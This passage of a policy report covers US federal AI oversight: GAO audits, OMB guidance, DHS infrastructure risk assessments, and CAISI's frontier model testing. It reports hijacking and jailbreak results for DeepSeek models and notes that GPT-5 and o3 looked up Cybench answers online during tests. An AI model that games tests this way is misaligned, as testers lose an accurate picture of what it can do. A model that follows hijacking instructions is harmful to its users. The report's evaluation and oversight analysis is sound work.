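GAO's July 2025 report on generative AI partly supports this view. The auditors interviewed officials at 12 agencies and studied the inventories of 11, all but the Defense Department. Officials at 10 of the 12 said existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could hinder its adoption. Eight agencies had trouble getting enough computing power or other technical resources, and seven had trouble with funding.

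But most of the policies that officials complained about were in other fields, such as data privacy, cybersecurity and purchasing. Three agencies described delays while commercial AI products waited for security approval under the government's cloud services program. Dropping the duty to notify people about AI decisions would not speed up any of this. M-25-21 does ask agencies to update their internal policies on technology, cybersecurity and privacy, which is closer to what the officials complained about.

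Agencies were also adopting AI quickly before the rules changed. Reported uses at the 11 agencies almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, and M-24-10 was in force for most of 2024. This does not prove that the older rules were harmless to adoption, because agencies did not have to meet the minimum practices until December. The count is also only a rough measure of actual use. Thirty percent of the 282 generative AI uses were still at the stage of stating a need and outlining requirements, and about 61% were for internal support work such as summarizing reports. GAO made no recommendations because it aimed only to describe what agencies were doing.

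### What OMB's guidance leaves agencies to work out

GAO's March 2026 privacy review examined the guidance itself more closely. In January 2025, the auditors held a three-day online panel with 12 experts from federal agencies, universities, nonprofits and companies. The panel identified ten privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. One risk is that AI can combine supposedly anonymous data sets and identify the people in them.

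GAO set aside three challenges that OMB could not reasonably address, such as gaps in the law, and compared the other ten with five OMB documents. The documents fully addressed the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of using privacy protections on a large scale, and partly addressed the other eight challenges. For example, M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems but does not explain how to keep sensitive data from leaking during the tests. This gap would directly affect the fraud detector, because testing it realistically requires real claims.

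GAO found that OMB had fully addressed only two of the ten challenges, but it did not rate any as wholly unaddressed. The ratings cover only OMB's guidance, not how agencies handle data. An agency with good privacy lawyers could fill the gaps itself, and one without them could mishandle data even under perfect guidance. Even if older privacy laws already apply to AI systems, agencies may need help applying them. In September 2022, GAO had found that officials at 20 of 24 large agencies had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies, and 13 of the 20 blamed a lack of federal guidance or expertise.

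GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks that agencies should consider when they update their policies. It also recommended that OMB issue guidance, or help agencies share information, on the eight partly addressed challenges, and suggested the Chief AI Officer Council as one place to do this. OMB did not comment on the draft, so it is not clear whether it accepts either recommendation.

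Agencies buy much of their AI, so a contract's terms can determine whether they can follow the risk rules. In its April 2026 review of purchasing, GAO examined 13 acquisitions: four each at the Defense Department and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common each problem is across government.

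The system most like the fraud detector is Automated Decision Support, which Veterans Affairs uses to help assess benefit claims. Department officials said they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor, and they found the department's standard security terms for AI contracts out of date. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, used an existing contract to get a planning tool quickly but could not make the vendor test it after the award. NIST officials said there are no well-defined, universal tests for AI yet. OMB can require testing, but each agency must still decide what a good test is and get the vendor to cooperate.

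None of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons from these purchases. Veterans Affairs dropped a model that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Nobody recorded the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, but they did not document this either.

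GAO recommended that the four agencies require staff to collect such lessons and send them to the General Services Administration's shared library. All agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The fix is modest and would cost little. It would be most useful if agencies also recorded why they abandoned a system, since companies selling similar products have no reason to disclose this.

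### Whether agencies have the people to do the work

Several of the minimum practices depend on staff time. In the fraud example, the model flagged 28,800 claims. If a caseworker needed half an hour to check each one, the checks would take 14,400 hours, or about a year of full-time work for eight people. The agency would need more people to review the impact assessment, monitor the model and hear appeals.

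Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to people. He would let AI agents run without a person in the loop only if they had minimal privileges and the department had a strong risk management framework and continuous monitoring.

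Rojas was giving his own view, mainly about IT work, so his remark does not show that the Agriculture Department has dropped human review of benefit decisions. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people in the loop. Rojas's remark does fit what GAO heard elsewhere. Six of the 12 agencies in the generative AI review had trouble hiring or training people with the right skills, and all five agencies that GAO interviewed about purchasing lacked access to technical experts.

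Staff cuts could undermine M-25-21 even if its text stays the same. OMB requires "suitable" human oversight for high-impact uses, and a short-staffed agency could decide that a quick look at a sample of flags is suitable. It could also seek a waiver by arguing that full review would impede critical operations. The waiver would be better for outsiders, because the agency would have to publish a summary of it.

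### What the rules do not cover

OMB's memo M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others use on their behalf. It excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from the practices required for high-impact AI. The Defense Department is exempt from the AI inventory, which makes it harder for outsiders to follow even its nonmilitary AI work.

The largest gap is that M-25-21 does not require anyone to examine models that the government does not use, however dangerous they may be. OMB also excludes work on tests and standards for the general public, which includes much of what NIST does. The gap exists because the AI in Government Act concerns agencies' own use of AI and gives OMB no general power over companies.

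The rules also barely cover the wider dangers of models that agencies do use, because agencies assess each use separately. Ten impact assessments of the same model could all leave out whether it can break into a computer network. M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but the purchasing section of M-25-21 has no equivalent provision.

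The rules also do not cover a power company's AI, even though its failure could hurt far more people than a faulty benefits model. Homeland Security covers that risk in its assessments of critical infrastructure, which depend on a different set of agencies and on information from private operators.

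## Homeland Security's AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tested whether agencies could assess AI risk by a shared method. It gave the agencies responsible for power, water, hospitals and other essential services 90 days to assess how AI could endanger those services and report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). All of them did so, but none measured both the likelihood and severity of harm, so DHS could not use the reports to decide which risks to address first.

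### The agencies behind the 16 sectors

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts it into 16 sectors, such as dams, financial services and food, and gives each sector at least one lead agency, known as a sector risk management agency. Nine agencies have this role: seven cabinet departments (Homeland Security, Defense, the Treasury, Energy, Transportation, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the General Services Administration.

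DHS does much of its work on these assessments through CISA, which coordinates across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA is also the lead agency for eight of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* lists these eight, which include chemicals, communications, dams and nuclear plants. CISA wrote the instructions for the AI assessments and, as lead agency, was also responsible for about half of the sectors that had to follow them.

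Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the lead agencies depend heavily on what those companies choose to tell them. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 audit in which lead agencies' officials said that voluntary participation and a lack of dedicated funding made it hard to assess risks well. Only the EPA had procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked. Seventeen of the 18 industry-run councils that represent the sectors told GAO that agencies had asked for their views for the AI assessments.

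### The template and the three kinds of risk

The assessments were due on January 29, 2024, and every year after that. In November and December 2023, CISA held a workshop for the lead agencies and gave them a template with sections for the agency's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and ways to reduce them. CISA's National Risk Management Center, which analyzes dangers to infrastructure, also wrote a guide that divided AI risks into three categories.

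The first category was attacks using AI, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write convincing messages that trick a water company's staff into revealing their passwords. These attacks can affect companies that don't use AI themselves. The second was attacks on AI systems, such as feeding false sensor readings to a model that controls how much chlorine goes into the water. The third was failures in AI design and implementation, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a model trained on data from wet years might badly misjudge water demand during a drought.

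These three categories help an agency consider risks other than hackers, but an agency could list plausible dangers in all three without deciding which matter most.

### What the 17 assessments contained

GAO reviewed the results in December 2024. It read 17 assessments, one for each sector and a separate one for elections, which are part of the government facilities sector. The auditors checked them for six activities drawn from federal guidance and discussed with experts, including some at DHS.

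| Activity | Assessments that fully did it | The other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two did it partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | 16 did it partly and one not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and magnitude of harm |
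| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One did not |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did it partly and ten not at all |

Only one of the 17 assessments gave the likelihood of any risk. None of them fully identified the risks, so that one must also have left out a threat, a vulnerability or an impact.

The agencies suggested sensible precautions, such as testing AI systems before use, keeping backups, and installing a kill switch in case someone compromises a system. But they mostly did not connect them to specific dangers. In one assessment, an agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable but did not name any.

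The template probably caused much of this. Most of the agencies told GAO they had followed it, and neither the template nor its guidance covered likelihood, the level of risk, or whether precautions matched the risks. The agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how companies were using AI. More time might have produced better data, but the template would still have had no place for the most important estimate.

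The grades are fairly coarse. An assessment that covered one of the four elements of risk got the same "partially addressed" grade as one that covered three. The auditors also checked only whether an element was present, not whether it was correct. They did not name the sectors because the information could be sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell which sector had the weakest assessment.

DHS still used CISA's comparison of the assessments in the safety guidelines for infrastructure operators that it published in April 2024. CISA found that companies had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. DHS also counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the assessments, including forecasting and the detection of unusual events.

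### Why ranking risks requires likelihoods

In an invented example, a department can afford to reduce only one of two risks to a power company over the next year. There is a 1% chance that attackers will use AI to break into the company's control systems and cause $500 million in damage. There is a 20% chance that a faulty AI forecast will lead the company to buy too little electricity, which would cost it $10 million.

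Multiplying each event's probability by the damage it would cause gives an expected loss of $5 million for the attack and $2 million for the bad forecast. If the department wants to prevent as much damage as possible, it should address the attack first.

Without the likelihoods, the department would know only that the attack would cost $500 million and the bad forecast $10 million. The attack would look 50 times as important, when its expected loss is only two and a half times as large. If the attack's chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected loss would be $500,000 and the bad forecast would be the bigger problem. The order changes at 0.4%, and the department can't tell from the damage figures whether the attack's chance is above or below that.

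Likelihoods also affect which precautions are worth buying. Suppose $1 million would halve the chance of the attack. If the chance is 1% to begin with, this would prevent $2.5 million in expected damage. If it is 0.1%, it would prevent only $250,000, and the department should probably spend the money on something else. GAO found that agencies had trouble matching precautions to risks, partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk.

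A government might reasonably rank a rare disaster higher than its expected loss alone would justify, especially if people could die or the power could stay off for weeks. But it would still need to know roughly how rare the disaster was, because it cannot give extra weight to every conceivable disaster.

### Are the likelihoods just guesses?

One possible objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses burn every year, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids. CISA officials told GAO that historical data on AI in these sectors was limited and might remain so. A made-up figure, such as 1%, could also do harm if officials stopped questioning it because it looked scientific.

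This is a good argument against relying on a single precise number, but a weaker one for leaving likelihood out. A department that spends money on preventing an attack has already judged how likely it is, even if only implicitly. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people see it and argue with it.

One answer is to use ranges. Suppose that specialists put the chance of the invented attack between 0.1% and 3%, and the chance of the bad forecast between 15% and 25%. The expected loss would then be $500,000 to $15 million from the attack and $1.5 million to $2.5 million from the forecast. These ranges overlap, so the department would not yet know which risk is bigger. But if further work raised the lowest estimate for the attack to 1%, its expected loss would be at least $5 million, more than the forecast's maximum, and the department could act without knowing the exact probability.

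Agencies can also estimate the probability of an event by breaking it into steps. There might be a 50% chance that a capable group tries to attack the company this year, a 20% chance that such a group gets into the office network, and a 10% chance that it gets from there to the control systems. Multiplying these gives 1%. This is useful for coordination because different people know about different steps. The NSA may know most about the attackers, CISA about how they get into networks, and the company's engineers about the control systems. The total would be too low, however, if the team didn't think of the route that attackers actually take.

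When data is scarce, agencies can also use expert elicitation, a structured way to ask specialists for probabilities. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, so that the most senior person does not sway the rest, and then the experts compare reasons and revise their estimates. The organizers can include questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. The estimates can still be wrong, because someone who predicts ordinary power cuts well may be bad at predicting a new kind of attack, and a whole group of experts can share a blind spot.

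In August 2024, CISA updated the AI risk assessment template to let agencies measure risks with percentages or rankings. A rough ranking with reasons would have been a big improvement on the assessments DHS received that January.

Any of these estimates would quickly become outdated, which is a strong reason to repeat the assessments every year. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes officials preparing for models such as Anthropic's Mythos to make cyberattacks much more powerful. An estimate from January 2024 would have been of little use by then.

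### What happened to the second round

CISA had started to fix the process before the audit came out. It held two workshops with the lead agencies in July 2024. The August template addressed most of the gaps, including how to match precautions to uses of AI, but did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. CISA planned another workshop for November, but only for the sectors it leads.

GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps in its guidance and template and share the updated versions with all the lead agencies. DHS agreed and estimated that it would finish new guidance by March 31, 2025, too late for the second round of assessments, which was due at the end of January.

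President Trump rescinded the order days before the second round was due, ending the yearly duty to assess AI risks. There is no public sign that agencies completed that round, but they might have kept such sensitive documents private anyway. The lead agencies still have a general duty to assess risks to their sectors under a defense law that Congress enacted in January 2021. They can include AI in that work, but the order's shared deadline no longer applies.

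The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and DHS now expects to carry it out by March 31, 2027, two years later than it first planned. DHS told GAO that the delay came from a wider review of infrastructure policy, which President Trump ordered in March 2025. The review paused work under an April 2024 memorandum that set out the roles of CISA and the lead agencies. DHS did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026 and said agencies would need more time after that to plan.

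DHS has some reason to wait if the lead agencies' duties are about to change. But a method for estimating likelihood would be useful whichever agency is in charge of a sector, and DHS could revise the list of recipients later.

The review could have produced its own ranking, because President Trump's order called for a national risk register by December 13, 2025, to guide federal budgets and private and state investment. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not find a public copy of the register or of the resilience strategy due in June 2025. The order also aims to give state and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. This could encourage local solutions, but a state would find it hard to assess a risk that comes from the same AI model in all 50 states.

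DHS also made it harder for companies to talk to the government in March 2025, when it ended the legal framework that had let agencies and industry councils discuss infrastructure in confidence since 2006. A power company has little reason to describe its weaknesses if its competitors or customers might read about them. In the summer of 2026, CISA set up a new framework for working with industry, called ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

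### The AI Action Plan's information-sharing center

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DHS to lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies and agencies could quickly exchange warnings about threats, weaknesses and incidents involving AI. Sectors such as water, finance and health care already have such centers.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said the planned AI information-sharing center was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. In July, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity weaknesses, according to Claims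 Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It is unclear whether this group replaces the planned center.

Sharing information is valuable, but it serves a different purpose from assessing risk. A warning about a flaw can help a water company decide what to fix today, but it doesn't help DHS judge whether water companies need help more than hospitals do. Over time, a record of incidents would give agencies some of the data they lacked in 2024 and improve their guesses about likelihood.

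A 2022 law could supply even more of this data. It provides for rules requiring infrastructure companies to report certain cyber incidents to CISA. The Congressional Research Service found that DHS's 2026 budget request would have kept most of the reporting program's funding while reducing or eliminating some of CISA's capacity to analyze the reports.

A report in August 2026 called for the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. This would give CISA another sector to assess. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services.

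### The loss of staff at CISA

CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and has not replaced the chief AI officer who left that year, Axios reported in May 2026. Those who left include key AI security experts, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and the agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since President Trump took office.

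*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported that the National Risk Management Center, which wrote the AI risk categories, would probably face significant cuts, though officials had not settled the details. The administration then asked Congress to cut the budget line that supports the center by 73% for 2026, from $134 million to $36 million.

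That was only a request, and Congress had not passed a full-year budget for CISA by March 10, 2026. The House had just approved $2.6 billion for the agency, compared with the $2.4 billion the administration wanted and $2.9 billion the year before. Still, the request shows how low a priority the administration gave to this kind of analysis. For the following year, it proposed cutting CISA by up to another $707 million and 766 jobs.

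The request would also have moved expertise around elsewhere in DHS. CISA's budget for infrastructure security would have nearly doubled, from $159 million to $303 million. But $238 million of the $303 million was a transfer from DHS's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which the administration wanted to close. Without the transfer, the budget would have fallen to about $65 million.

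CISA has since tried to rebuild its workforce. It planned to hire more than 300 people in 2026, and by September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that Andersen, by then acting director, was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. This is understandable when attacks are increasing, but it may delay the hiring of analysts who compare long-term risks.

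Andersen insists that CISA can do its job, and the June 2026 order on advanced AI gave it several new tasks. But some experts doubted that the agency was good at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts, and it produced the flawed 2023 template while it still had the staff it later lost. More staff alone might therefore not bring better assessments.

The staff losses probably did not cause the assessments to lapse, because President Trump rescinded the order before most of the losses happened. But they would make the assessments harder to restart. Someone has to design a better template, train nine agencies to use it and compare the results, and new employees cannot learn this work quickly.

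There is little public information on how the cuts have affected CISA's work. In August 2026, a group of House Democrats asked GAO to investigate (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). By November, CISA was absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

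## Joint testing of frontier models by CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

The infrastructure assessments relied heavily on what companies told the government about their use of AI. CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce also test companies' frontier models directly, by giving them dangerous tasks and recording how well they do. Several leading developers let CAISI test models before release, but they have no legal duty to do so or to act on the results.

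### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models by type of danger and by whether the work was classified. The Commerce Department had the broadest role, which it carried out through the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

| Agency | Testing job | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
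| Commerce | Unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and of models' ability to act dangerously on their own | Test at least two models before release within 180 days |
| NSA | Classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks | Develop the capability within 120 days |
| Energy | Classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risks | Seek to develop the capability within 120 days |
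| Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce | A plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risks | Finish the plan within 210 days |

The agencies divided the work according to what each knew. Commerce staff can check whether a model finds flaws in public software, but only someone with the right clearance can judge whether an answer comes close to a nuclear secret.

Any agency that tested a model had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, so one office could see all of them. If an agency found that a model could do serious harm to public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer, so companies had one office to deal with.

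The memorandum left companies free to refuse, and George Mason University's Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience questioned whether voluntary participation would be enough. The target of two models was also modest, because the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as FedScoop pointed out.

This division is no longer in force because President Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Its 15 addressees do not include the Secretary of Commerce.

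The new testing duties mostly reflect the White House's aim of making the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use reliable and controllable. A model could pass all of these tests and still help a stranger build a weapon. The NSA and other security agencies must also form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships may include joint attempts to make models misbehave. Some developers may therefore deal with several federal testing teams, which have to coordinate their approaches only "when practicable".

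CAISI kept its role because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact for testing and the AI Action Plan had assigned it work. But a commerce secretary cannot order the NSA or the Energy Department to hand over test results the way the president did in 2024.

### The members of the TRAINS Taskforce

NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to carry out the new memorandum. The AI Safety Institute chaired the group, and its first members came from Commerce, Defense (including the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office), Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

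The members share expertise and equipment, and jointly develop tests, assess risks and conduct red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

A single agency would struggle to test frontier models alone because the expertise is spread across several. In biology, for example, a biologist from the National Institutes of Health might know which laboratory step beginners usually fail. A national laboratory could check whether a model's advice on that step would work, and CAISI's engineers could turn the result into a test they can repeat on every new model.

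The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, a sign of interest, but NIST did not name the new members or describe what each contributed. A month later, President Trump rescinded the memorandum that the taskforce was meant to carry out, so the May count cannot show whether agencies are still sending people.

### The agreements with five companies

The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

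On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that all these agreements allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. NIST said that the changes to the older agreements followed Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed.

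CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if it started when the first agreements were announced, which is a respectable pace for a small center. The total is hard to interpret, though, because NIST did not break it down by company or subject, and an evaluation could be anything from a quick check of one skill to weeks of work by several agencies.

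### How an evaluation works

NIST says that developers who agree to take part frequently give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 40, its score of 30% doesn't measure whether it could solve the 60 it refused, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

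CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with American ones. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. These versions still had their refusal training, so their scores may understate what the models could do with no safeguards.

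The testers then assess risks by subject. One of CAISI's cybersecurity tests uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the possible credit, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

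CAISI's published biology test is less informative about danger because it doesn't score accuracy. The testers ask sensitive questions and record whether the model answers and in how much detail. A model that invents a detailed but useless procedure could therefore look worse than one that gives a short, correct answer. This is a reasonable way to test safeguards, which should stop both answers, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help someone make a pathogen.

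CAISI also reads records of what models did during tests, because a high score can be misleading. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST reported that GPT-5 found an answer online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. Looking up a solution does not show that a model could break into a system whose weaknesses nobody has written about.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where specialists can use information about real weapons or attacks. The public learns almost nothing about these tests, which is understandable because a good description of what a model got right could help an attacker.

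Staff from other agencies may join a CAISI evaluation and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers receive the findings and can use them to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". NIST does not describe CAISI as having the power to delay a release or require a fix.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI released at least four between September 2025 and July 2026. The first compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

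DeepSeek's models did worse on nearly everything, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The largest differences were in security:

- **Hijacking:** AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
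- **Jailbreaking:** With a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports the test results alongside Lutnick's broader conclusion that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support concern about the security of the tested models, but not a verdict on foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested one Chinese company's models.

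The models grouped as "American AI" also differed in performance. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST listed Cybench scores of 73.5 for GPT-5, 46.9 for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 40.0 for DeepSeek V3.1, which put DeepSeek much closer to Opus 4 than Opus 4 was to GPT-5. But on another cyber benchmark, both American models scored about 66 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7.

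CAISI's next report on DeepSeek was less favorable to American models on cost. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, it reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing that result is some evidence that the testers were not choosing findings to suit Lutnick.

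### How CAISI measures a model's lag

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public tasks, which DeepSeek had less opportunity to train its model on.

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from the study of school exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

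p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

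CAISI's single score gives five subjects equal weight, but the gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 varied widely by subject. On three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On the cyber test, it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, though CAISI had estimated the 32% from a sample of the tasks. Giving more weight to mathematics or hacking would change the estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 lags.

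In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's overall abilities matched those of an American model released six months earlier, but its cyber abilities matched those of one released only four months earlier. The four-month figure matters more to an agency planning its defenses against hackers.

That report also shows how hard it is to compare safeguards fairly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, while the American models in the safeguards tests had their usual filters on. This comparison is right for assessing misuse by criminals, who can also download GLM-5.2. It is a less fair comparison of the companies' services, and CAISI warned that testing Z.ai's own service might give different results.

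GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks and had no openly malicious purpose. Testing only openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much better than they were.

### The chemistry benchmark made with Scale AI

In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center, by then called CAISSI. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025 under a cooperative research agreement. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

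DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on clearly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were. Even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

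The last result is probably the most useful to developers, because it suggests that teaching a model to recognize danger is not enough unless the model also answers accordingly. The accuracy scores are harder to turn into a risk assessment. Scale wants to know how much a model would help a novice, but testing models on a set of questions cannot measure this alone. Researchers would also need to compare novices who use a model with those who have only a search engine and a textbook.

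Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models to pass, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. The company also has a commercial interest in more such projects. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cared about, and that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself.

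### What voluntary testing can and cannot do

CAISI has technical staff who can design tests, reproduce developers' results and notice when a model has found an answer online. It also has access that most outside researchers lack, including to unreleased models with weaker safeguards. Through TRAINS, it can draw on other agencies' knowledge of weapons and attackers. Rebuilding this combination from scratch would take a long time.

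Companies have reasons to cooperate. A developer can learn about a dangerous flaw before its customers do, and may get advice based on secret information unavailable elsewhere. A voluntary arrangement may also encourage engineers to speak openly because they are not giving evidence to a regulator, whereas a company under compulsion might hand over only what the law required.

Companies have the least incentive to cooperate when the government most needs them to. A company that expects a bad result, or is racing a competitor to release a model, could give the testers little time or withdraw. CAISI could complain, and other parts of the government might be able to pressure the company, but the testing agreements would not keep the model off the market.

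Voluntary agreements also do little about models that anyone can download. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. That was quick and gave network defenders a useful warning, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. The report noted that users who run such a model themselves can also remove its safeguards.

Most of what CAISI learns about unreleased American models stays private, so the public has little basis for judging the testing. In November 2026, the headline of Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) described the center as having no reports and no head.

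### Three heads in 2026

At least three people were appointed to lead the center in 2026. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and led CAISI when it announced the May 2026 agreements. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

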